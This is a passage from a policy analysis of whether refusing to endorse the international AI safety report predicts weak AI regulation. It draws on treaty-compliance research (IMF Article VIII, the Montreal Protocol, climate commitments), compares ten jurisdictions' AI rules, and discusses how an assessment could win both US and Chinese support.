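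The refusals are only ten months old, too recent for anyone to test these claims on AI assessments. The closest evidence comes from treaties. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether treaties constrain governments, by changing what they do, or screen them, by attracting mostly governments that would have complied anyway.

### Treaties that ask for little

By the early 1990s, a group of scholars had noticed that governments mostly keep their treaties, although few treaties punish violations, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the observation but disputed the conclusion, because governments choose which treaties to write and rarely write one they expect to break.

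They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts in her district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

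Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries both charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more each country gains by cheating, so the longer retaliation must last to deter it. A 5 percent cut needs only two periods of retaliation. The deepest cut that can be sustained is about 37 percent, and it requires the threat of permanent retaliation.

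Some famous arms treaties look shallow by this measure. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was not building any. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 percent by 1985. Both countries could comply and still carry out much of what they had already planned.

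Downs and colleagues admit exceptions. The START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without strong enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of the cut. They also concede that any estimate of a treaty's depth is crude, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the treaty. Their argument shows that a high rate of compliance cannot prove that treaties have an effect, but it does not rule out that they do.

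### The dispute over the IMF's currency rules

The best-known test concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for everyday international trade, so an importer can always get the foreign currency to pay a supplier. A government that is short of foreign currency will be tempted to break the promise. The IMF does not reward members for accepting the article or punish them for declining.

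In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons reported that signing made countries up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, after allowing for measurable differences such as economic growth. She argued that governments that sign risk losing investors' trust if they go back on their word.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. She found that most of the change came before the signature. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before they signed. In those four years, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The IMF's own practice helps to explain this, since it usually urged a country to sign only after the country had lifted most of its restrictions.

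Researchers can adjust for measurable factors such as income or trade, but not easily for a government's commitment to open markets, which may lead it both to sign and to avoid restrictions. Von Stein therefore modeled the decisions to sign and to restrict together, allowing the unmeasured influences on them to be correlated. Among signatories, the correlation was −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the unmeasured qualities that made countries sign also made them less likely to restrict. After this adjustment, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had stopped restricting, and by almost nothing after that.

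She concluded that signing mainly identifies countries that already intend to comply. Governments that do not intend to comply stay out because they would have to liberalise before joining.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Even a government that means to comply will face a crisis one day, and its signature may then stop it from imposing restrictions. They also argued that a treaty may cause good behaviour before signing, if governments prepare for a promise they know will be embarrassing to break.

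Simmons and Hopkins's statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's model includes a variable that marks every year after a country has signed. This variable predicts signing almost perfectly, so the model cannot produce reliable estimates. When Simmons and Hopkins reran it without allowing for unmeasured influences, the estimated effect was only 16 points for countries one year past their last restriction. Allowing for those influences reduced it to 13, so most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, such as how each one handled the passage of time.

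They then tried to match each signatory with a non-signatory that had the same recent history of restrictions and was similar in income, trade, democracy and other respects. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories they could study. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict than their matches, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 43.

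| Estimate | What it allows for | Fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison of signatories and non-signatories | Nothing | 50 points |
| Simmons, 2000 | Measured differences between countries | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Unmeasured differences as well | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Measured differences, by pairing similar countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

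Matching cannot rule out an unmeasured difference between the paired countries, which was von Stein's original point. It also leaves out signatories that had no good match, and these may have been the most committed. The size of the constraining effect is therefore uncertain and could be close to zero or about a quarter.

But both sides agree that signatories restrict much less than other countries. In the raw data, signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. Even long before they signed, future signatories restricted less than countries that never signed. Not signing was therefore a useful predictor of restrictions, whatever caused them.

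The IMF data don't cover governments that sign and later leave, because members cannot formally withdraw from Article VIII. The United States is such a case, since it was on the safety report's list in 2025 but not in 2026.

### CFC cuts before and after the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty raises the same question, since the countries that signed early may have been planning to cut CFCs anyway. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, using emission cuts from the late 1980s. If each country acted only in its own interest, richer countries should have cut more, in rough proportion to national income. The data fitted this pattern, and countries with more political and civil freedom also cut more. Sandler and Murdoch's earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, also found that the cuts were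 consistent with non-cooperative behaviour.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates filled in by a formula, and that they overstated the cuts countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme. The formula seems to have produced the link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the reported figures, the simple relationship disappeared.

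Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, answered that governments in the 1980s could respond only to the information they had, which was the data set Murdoch and Sandler had used. That is a fair reason to use the data to model what policymakers believed, but a weaker reason to rely on it for how much countries actually cut, and their original conclusion depends on the actual cuts.

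Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated how CFC production changes as countries grow richer, using data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the treaty's controls began. Production per person rose until income reached about $16,000 a year in 1986 prices, then began to fall. Most developing countries were far below that level. By extending the trend, Swanson and Mason estimated that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty.

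This projection assumes that countries would have kept behaving as they did before 1988, despite what scientists later learned. Still, it suggests how the treaty could have had little effect at first and a large effect later. The first signatories were mostly rich countries that had their own reasons to cut CFCs. The treaty mattered more for countries that joined later and would otherwise have increased their use.

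An early refusal may therefore be a poor predictor of a country's eventual policy. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987 but joined within five years, once the treaty offered them money.

### Climate commitments and IPCC participation

Climate policy is a closer parallel, because governments can endorse the science, join the treaty and still do little at home. Dolsak (2001), in *Mitigating Global Climate Change*, ranked 91 countries' commitment on a scale, with signing and ratifying the UN climate convention near the bottom, reporting emissions and promising to limit them higher up, and costly domestic policies at the top. She found that a country's commitment depended mostly on its own incentives, and less on how much its actions could affect global emissions.

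Most members of the oil exporters' group OPEC had signed and ratified the convention, but none of them had reported their emissions or promised to reduce them. Norway, another oil exporter, had also ratified it, and it had raised its carbon taxes and was helping to pay for projects abroad. Ratification alone therefore did not distinguish Norway from these OPEC members.

Refusing a binding treaty seems to be more informative than declining to endorse an assessment. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares the United States and Australia, which did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol at the time, with Japan, Russia, Canada and the European Union, which did. Countries with more demanding targets generally faced stronger political opposition at home. A refusal to ratify therefore reflected the cost of the target, which would also make domestic rules harder to pass. But even here the link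 was weak, since Canada ratified the protocol, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew in 2011.

Research on the IPCC mostly explains who takes part, and does not test whether taking part leads to stronger climate laws. *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* finds that how many authors a country has depends on its income, population, higher education and whether it speaks English. English-speaking developing countries have 2.5 times as many authors as other developing countries. These factors measure scientific capacity and may be unrelated to a government's climate policy.

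Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, examine governments' comments on drafts of the IPCC's summary. They attribute governments' efforts to influence the text to national interests. Heavy participation may therefore come both from governments that want strong climate policy and from governments that fear it, as the records of Saudi Arabia and the Caribbean states suggest. IPCC membership is no better a predictor of regulation, because nearly every government belonged before the United States withdrew.

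### How much of this applies to an assessment

Neither AI assessment requires governments to change anything, so endorsing one has no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense, and every endorser complies automatically.

A treaty also constrains a government through a promise that the government can break. A finance minister who signs Article VIII and then blocks payments has broken a public commitment, and investors may notice. Endorsing an assessment involves no such commitment. Campaigners may use the report's findings to embarrass a government that endorsed it, but they can do the same to one that refused.

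Joining requirements screen out uncommitted states only if they are hard to meet, and the assessments require little. The IMF would encourage a country to sign only after it had dismantled its currency controls, whereas a country joining the safety report's panel has to find a suitable expert. A government with no interest in regulating AI can do that as easily as one with an AI bill before parliament, so the list of endorsers includes both.

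A state can endorse the report and still regulate AI lightly. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praises the report for highlighting model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and calls global risk management frameworks "still immature". India's own approach to AI developers nevertheless rests on voluntary guidelines.

The only finding about treaties that could also apply to scientific assessments is that staying out helps predict a state's later behavior. As the example with invented numbers showed, a refusal can be stronger evidence than an endorsement, but only if the state's reason for refusing is connected with regulation.

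It is harder to see how a refusal could cause weaker rules. A government without an adviser on the panel has less early knowledge of the findings, and officials who want regulation cannot cite a report their own government helped produce. Either could matter in a small country with few AI specialists. They probably matter less in the United States, where the federal government tests models itself, companies reviewed the report, and anyone can download it.

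### Ten jurisdictions compared

Bengio and colleagues found in the second safety report that most ways of managing AI risk were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to legally require some of them. In 2025, for example, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

The table shows whether each jurisdiction endorsed the 2026 report and how it regulates AI. The American and EU rows are current to August 2026 and the others to early 2026, so laws passed since then could change an entry.

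| Jurisdiction | On the 2026 report's list | Binding frontier rules in force | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Not federally, but yes in California | Voluntary federal testing, state laws |
| China | Yes | Yes, on a broad definition | Security assessments and registration for public generative AI services |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | AI Act duties for general-purpose models |
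| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute |
| Japan | Yes | No | A 2025 law that promotes AI and has no penalties |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, with fines suspended at first | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| India | Yes | No | Guidelines published in November 2025 |
| Canada | Yes | No | A proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 |
| Brazil | Yes | No | A bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 |
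| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | A non-binding charter |

Three of the nine endorsers have binding rules, counting China, which is the hardest to classify. China's rules since 2023 apply to services offered to the public, and they address content and social stability more than loss of control or misuse by terrorists, but developers of powerful models still have to comply with them. Under a narrower definition, only two endorsers have binding frontier rules.

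Only one of the ten jurisdictions in the table, the United States, declined to endorse, so we can't estimate how often refusers regulate. We also can't tell whether declining is associated with weaker regulation. If we count the United States as having no binding rules, seven of the ten have none, so a jurisdiction picked at random would lack them 70 percent of the time. We would expect the American result even if endorsement and regulation were unrelated.

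Counting California's law reverses the result, because the single refuser then has binding rules and most of the endorsers don't. Whether to count it matters because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and the law also covers developers based elsewhere if they make large models available in the state.

Adding more countries would not help much. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain are also on the report's list and have binding rules, but their rules all come from the same EU law. Paraguay, which voted against the UN panel's members, would add a second refusal, but it has no leading AI developers to regulate, so outsiders could hardly tell whether its government had chosen weak rules or never needed any.

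Support for the more demanding document of September 2026, a call for mandatory testing, does not match existing law either. Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed it at its launch although neither had such rules, while China did not sign. But the call was about future policy, so signing it may predict later regulation better than the table suggests.

### The United States from the Biden order to the midterms

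Most of the changes that weakened federal AI rules came before the United States declined to endorse the safety report, so the refusal can't have caused them.

| Date | Event | Effect on developers' legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump repeals President Biden's 2023 order on AI | Ends a federal duty to report safety tests |
| July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | None |
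| September 2025 | California passes a law on frontier developers | Adds duties from January 2026 |
| December 2025 | Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws | None by itself |
| December 2025 | New York passes a similar law | Adds duties from January 2027 |
| February 2026 | The United States is missing from the safety report | None |
| May 2026 | Three more developers agree to federal testing | None, because testing is voluntary |
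| June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | None, because access is voluntary |

Biden's order had used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report on the training of very large models and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day, 20 January 2025. That month's safety report still listed the adviser nominated under Biden, so someone relying on the American endorsement would have predicted the wrong direction for American regulation.

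The federal government then tried to stop states from regulating AI where it had not. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration thought too burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the California and New York laws remain valid unless Congress or a court overrides them.

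California's law applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The largest of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to get permission before releasing a model, so both are less strict than the testing the September call demanded. But both laws are enforceable, and no federal rule on frontier models is.

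After the refusal, the federal government became somewhat more involved in checking new models. In May 2026 its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under Biden.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, creates a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. It does not specify what officials should do with the access beyond identifying covered models, and it never directly mentions testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge,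 and gives the standards institute that houses CAISI only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new process would connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

These steps do not legally bind companies, so the forecast that there would be no binding federal rules after the refusal has held so far. But a forecast that federal oversight would keep weakening would have been wrong, because the federal government had more formal access to unreleased models in June than in February 2026.

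The administration is also willing to put heavy pressure on individual companies. A national security memorandum of 5 June tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. In July Cameron Kerry, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, criticised what he called an "embargo on Anthropic's latest models", which he thought had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. These measures could affect a developer more than a fine from California. They are hard to place on a scale from weak to strong regulation because they rest on official discretion rather than published duties that apply to every company.

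Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. A federal bill on frontier AI is now more likely to reach a vote, and a federal ban on state laws is probably less likely to. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each house. He still opposed new AI rules in September, so binding federal rules remain unlikely before the next presidential term unless he changes his mind or an incident changes the votes in Congress.

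### Europe's delay and its new powers

The European Union has been on the safety report's list since the interim edition, and it has both weakened and strengthened its AI rules in that time. In 2026 it finished the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. The package delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes such as hiring, credit or policing, from August 2026 to December 2027, Tanner and colleagues report.

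The delay did not cover general-purpose models, which are the subject of the safety report. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models itself, order a company to withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's transparency rules also took effect that day.

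The EU's endorsement of the report could not have predicted both changes, since they went in different directions. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, before the first full safety report, already contained the timetable for general-purpose models and was a much better guide than the endorsement.

### What a refusal adds to a forecast

By the start of February 2026, the repeal of the Biden order and the campaign against state laws had already made a binding federal law on frontier models unlikely. The lack of a US endorsement of the safety report was consistent with that expectation but added very little evidence for it.

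The absence of a US adviser was also a poor guide to everything except federal legislation. It did not help predict the agreements with CAISI, Executive Order 14409 or the pressure on Anthropic. State legislatures had passed their laws regardless of whether the federal government sent an adviser, and the November elections depended on many other things.

A British refusal would be more informative, because Britain's policy is unsettled. The government said in 2024 that it wanted to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by early 2026. If Britain took its own name off the list, observers would have good reason to expect the promised law not to come. Canada and Brazil have also considered AI laws without passing them, so a refusal by either would be worth investigating.

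Even then, draft laws, the budgets and powers of testing institutes, and the positions of the people who can block a bill are more direct evidence of whether a country will regulate. For the United States, how California's law fares in court and the first bills of the new Congress will be far better evidence than whether the country rejoins the endorsers of the next report.

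## Designing an assessment that the United States and China would both back

The United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, according to UN panel estimates quoted by UN News (2026). An international rule on the most capable models would achieve little if either country ignored it. The two countries' companies also hold most of the unpublished evidence about what those models can do.

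Both governments backed the first full safety report, but only China backed the second. Between the two, the United States changed administrations and the procedure stayed almost the same, so better procedures might not have kept American support. Procedures can still change what a government has to accept to take part, and how much everyone else loses if it stays away.

### What each government has asked for

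American officials mostly say what they do not want. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" it (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, said in May that the government did not want to stifle innovation and that keeping the American lead over China was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

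At a conference in Shanghai in July, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for open-source sharing, for AI to remain under human control, and for countries not to place their own security above that of others (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, in the state-run Global Times). The last request is probably aimed at American limits on chip exports. At the UN, China has also asked for capacity-building and attention to countries at different stages of development. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai says the UN panel's job is to produce a "factual baseline" that every country can refer to.

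The two governments agree more about the risks than about who should deal with them. Both say humans must stay in control of AI and want to prevent its misuse. But the United States objects to the UN having any mandate over AI, to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and to anything that could lead to regulation. Rewording a finding would not answer any of these objections, though a different host might answer some. It is unknown whether a different text would have kept the United States in the safety report.

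### Whether governments should approve the text

The first draft of the UN panel's founding resolution, dated 19 March 2025, proposed a committee of 20 experts and an advisory committee of 40 government appointees elected by the General Assembly. The final resolution created only the panel of 40 experts.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for 134 developing countries, describes the dispute behind the change in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted governments to be able to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have more influence over the choice of experts. The richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own working rules. Oweke represented one side,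 and a European delegate might describe the negotiations differently.

Before the negotiations began, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had recommended the opposite in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They wanted the UN to copy the IPCC, with scientists and governments writing the report together. They argued that the bargaining has value beyond the report, because the officials involved also work on AI policy at home and meet again in other negotiations. They admitted that the model might be too ambitious, since the IPCC has become more politicised and later bodies that imitated it have had less influence.

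An approval stage would be a bigger problem for AI assessments than for the IPCC's, because AI changes faster than the climate does. Even at the slower of the UN panel's estimated rates, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle more than triples between one yearly report and the next. A summary that took governments several years to approve would describe models that few people still used.

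Letting governments approve each sentence would probably not win over the United States either. American officials had that veto at the IPCC and gave it up, and China would get it too, which is the kind of influence American officials complain about. China has less reason to object, since it already uses the IPCC's sessions to change the text. But it has backed both AI assessments without this power, so approval isn't necessary to keep its support.

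### Footnotes and votes

Governments could have some influence over the text without each holding a veto. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out the Oxford plan for an advisory council. The General Assembly would elect 40 countries to the council for three years, with three or four seats reserved for each region and a norm of including the leading AI countries. The idea comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board has 35 governments, and the UN's civil aviation body, whose council has 36.

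The experts' draft would stand unless two thirds of the council, or 27 of its 40 members, voted to change it, so 14 members could block a change. Any member could add a footnote recording its dissent. The proposal compares this to a treaty reservation, which lets a government join a treaty while rejecting one paragraph.

These rules would have prevented several of the failures in environmental assessments. A few governments could not have stopped the others from approving a summary, as they did with GEO-7, and a single delegation could not have held up a sentence for days. But a bloc of 27 governments could delete a true finding over the scientists' objections. IPCC authors can usually prevent such deletions by pointing to the underlying chapters.

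The right to record dissent in footnotes suits China better than the United States. China used this kind of right in 2008, when it approved the agricultural assessment but recorded its objection to the section on biotechnology. The safety report's original rules gave the United States a similar right. If those rules still applied in 2026, the United States chose to leave rather than use it. In the UN version, a council of governments could also outvote American officials, which is close to what they object to.

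A footnote naming the dissenters can also discourage dissent. Saudi Arabia once dropped an objection at the IPCC to avoid appearing as the only dissenter. Such a footnote would have less effect on the United States, which often votes alone at the UN.

A report should keep disagreements among scientists separate from governments' objections, because otherwise readers could not tell whether a footnote reflected a gap in the evidence or a trade dispute. In Tech Policy Press, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden proposed that the UN panel print competing scientific views side by side, with the evidence for each and a rating of how strong that evidence is.

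### One broad report or two

Pouget and colleagues proposed splitting the work because they thought no single report could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to everyone. The UN would produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments heavily involved. A separate body of independent scientists would report at least yearly on the risks of the most advanced systems, with governments limited to steps such as endorsing the questions. The two bodies could share advisers and sign an agreement under which the UN formally asked for the yearly reports. Pouget and colleagues warned against closer ties because a delay in the UN's negotiations could then hold up the scientists' work.

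The UN panel that governments ended up with consists of independent experts, reports every year, and covers seven areas, from economics to child safety. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this combination because they feared that a purely scientific process at the UN would dilute the content on AI risks and lose the political support that comes from involving governments. The first fear has not come true so far, since the panel's central warning was about safeguards. It is too early to judge the second, because governments have received only a preliminary report.

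The closest existing model for the panel is UNSCEAR, the UN committee on radiation. The General Assembly appoints its scientists, and governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would work for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR does not address economic benefits or safety standards. Among UN scientific bodies, UNSCEAR is also the best guide to what the United States will tolerate, since the American withdrawal order of January 2026 did not cover it.

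The breadth of a report affects the two governments differently from what Pouget and colleagues expected in 2024. Under Trump, the United States has wanted less said about existential risk, and it left the safety report just as the report narrowed its scope. Pouget and colleagues had thought that a broad report might lead Britain and the United States to complain about diluting the risks, while a narrow focus on advanced AI might frustrate countries more worried about missing out on the technology, including China and France.

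China has stayed with both the narrow report and the broad one, so its support does not seem to depend on either scope. A chapter on benefits might help with both governments, because China wants the technology to spread to poorer countries and American officials want to hear about growth and adoption. When the two agreed on a new AI dialogue in September, the White House described its subject as "risks and benefits" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

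But a broader report gives governments more to dispute, especially if it moves from benefits to policies, as GEO-7 did. An AI report could describe what a technology has done for crop yields or diagnosis without going on to discuss policies.

### Who hosts and who pays

The American objection is mostly about the institution, so the choice of host comes closest to answering it. Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for the independent report. The table adds whether the United States and China now belong to each one.

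| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Inclusiveness | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak | Member | Not a member |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Member | Partner, not a member |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Scientific bodies join, not governments | Scientific bodies join, not governments |

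National bodies that test advanced models formed the network of institutes in 2024, under President Biden, and the United States still belongs to it under Trump. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first joint guidance on how to evaluate AI systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

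The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which probably makes membership easier to defend in Washington. US participation in the network also shows that the administration will cooperate with other governments on AI if the work is technical and the UN is not in charge.

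The network's main weakness as a host is that China is not a member. Pouget and colleagues called Chinese inclusion crucial and wondered whether the existing members would welcome a Chinese institute. Americans who accept the network because it consists of friendly countries might object if China joined. But China would have little reason to back a report written by a network that excludes it.

The OECD has long experience with yearly expert reports and has worked with companies on AI reporting. China can take part as a partner, but other countries often see the OECD as a club of rich nations. The International Science Council is an association of scientific bodies, so no government would have to join. However, it depends on project funding, and Pouget and colleagues doubted that it would have enough leverage in dealing with AI companies.

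Britain is the only host whose report has listed both the United States and China as backers. Its AI institute has staff who understand advanced models, and it is an American ally that China has been willing to work with. But the work would depend on funding from one government, which could stop paying. A later British government could also use the secretariat for its own ends, even though the Chair controls the text.

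The UN panel's named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The Umeå researchers suggested that governments pay into a common pool so that no donor's money could be traced to a particular report. They also wanted the scientists clearly separated from the secretariat, which they say is part of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and turned to a group of UN agencies instead. If both accounts are right, the UN has ended up with an arrangement its members tried to avoid.

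Neither the United States nor China is among the panel's named donors. This protects the panel from the suspicion that one rival has bought its findings, but it also means that neither country loses money by ignoring them.

### How to choose the authors

The UN panel allows at most two members per nationality, so the United States and China have equal numbers of members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report lists Haitao Song and Jian Wang as the Chinese members. American companies have more influence than these equal numbers suggest. Four of the 40 experts work mainly for large American technology firms, according to Oweke, and some of these firms face accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

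Independence from these companies was one of the few things governments broadly agreed on during the negotiations. Publishing the experts' interests would be a small burden for the panel. The Umeå researchers compared three existing practices. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review them confidentially. The researchers recommended the most open of the three, along with rules on when members must withdraw from discussions. One of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes partly from a supporter.

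They also argued that nobody could tell whether the panel emphasized catastrophic risk because of the evidence or because some of its best-known members study it. That complaint could apply to almost any list of experts, and publishing the method for choosing topics would answer most of it. They were also unsure whether governments could filter the panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries, though the UN's rules give governments no such power.

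Governments could vote on each expert separately, which would have let Ukraine oppose the Russian nominee and support everyone else. But a majority could then remove any scientist whose views it disliked, and rival governments would be tempted to reject each other's candidates in retaliation. Consulting governments confidentially before the Secretary-General settles the list would do less harm, though it would make the selection less transparent, and the American delegate complained about transparency.

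Morse and colleagues favoured experts with no current ties to governments or industry, chosen for particular subjects and approved by their council of 40 countries. The General Assembly's rules on such ties are weaker and allowed four company employees onto the panel. Stricter rules would make the panel more credible in general but would probably not change the American position, which had little to do with the experts.

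### Getting evidence from companies

Published research is often out of date by the time an assessment can cite it, and developers keep much of the newest data private. The Umeå researchers pointed out that the UN panel warned against relying on companies to assess their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence those companies produced, including benchmark scores. A panel with no access to the models has few alternatives to such evidence.

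Pouget and colleagues suggested that developers give their test results, usage statistics and observed harms to an intermediary that both sides trust. The intermediary would remove names and sensitive details, combine the figures from several companies and pass them on to the scientists. Companies might share this information if the law protected them from being punished for what they shared, or if it required them to report. National testing institutes seem well placed to be intermediaries, though companies may share less with institutes that also enforce the law, such as the EU's AI Office.

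Morse and colleagues would add an industry council that met at least three times a year and included small firms and companies that use AI as well as those that build it. It could comment on drafts and add its own footnotes if all its members agreed. Regular meetings might make companies more willing to share what they know, but would also give them a chance to shape the report. Morse and colleagues would therefore keep people with current industry ties off the main committee and allow no more than three in each working group.

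Control over data gives the United States more power over an assessment than its vote does. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. A company that depends on the department's goodwill is unlikely to send confidential test results to an international panel against the administration's wishes. Chinese developers are probably no freer to do so. The investigation into the origins of COVID-19 failed to reach a conclusion partly because one government withheld records, and two governments could withhold data from an AI assessment.

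Each country would also fear helping its rival. Detailed results on what a model can do in cyberattacks are useful to attackers and to competing developers. Results that combine data from several companies, and report only whether a capability exists and how well safeguards worked against it, would reveal less. They would also be less useful to scientists, who could not check how they were obtained.

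### Offering something in return

China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after richer countries offered to pay for replacing CFCs. An AI assessment could likewise offer members training, computing time or tests of how models perform in their languages. Developers train most models for only a few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so most countries would find such tests useful. These benefits would respond to the request for capacity-building that China and the Group of 77 made at the UN.

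China no longer needs payment in return for backing an assessment. In November it announced $20 million for cooperation among Asia-Pacific economies, part of it for institutions working on digital technology. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, most of them in the developing world. Benefits for developing countries might still matter to China, because it has presented itself as their supporter.

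China lacks access to the best chips, and the United States will not trade those for a signature on a report. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls again on 16 November. The new rules also cover data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

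An assessment would appeal most to the United States if it gave American officials better evidence about Chinese models. Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. In return, China would have to receive comparable evidence about American ones. The two governments would have to arrange this exchange deliberately, and a public report cannot provide it.

Disputes over benefits such as training can also block the scientific work, as the Biological Weapons Convention talks have shown. An AI assessment would avoid this if a separate fund, with its own budget and decision-making, provided the training.

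### Technical agencies and the US-China talks

American technical staff have kept working with other governments in the network of institutes while political leaders rejected global governance. An agency could therefore back a report that a foreign ministry would refuse to back. For example, the report could list the American testing centre as a contributor without presenting this as the endorsement of the United States.

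The United States and China last held official AI talks in May 2024, under Biden, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, describes the gap of more than two years as remarkable for the two leading AI powers. Xiao thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

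| Date in 2026 | What the two governments did |
|---|---|
| May | Agreed in Beijing to begin a dialogue on AI, and discussed how to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models |
| September | Agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November | Agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI |

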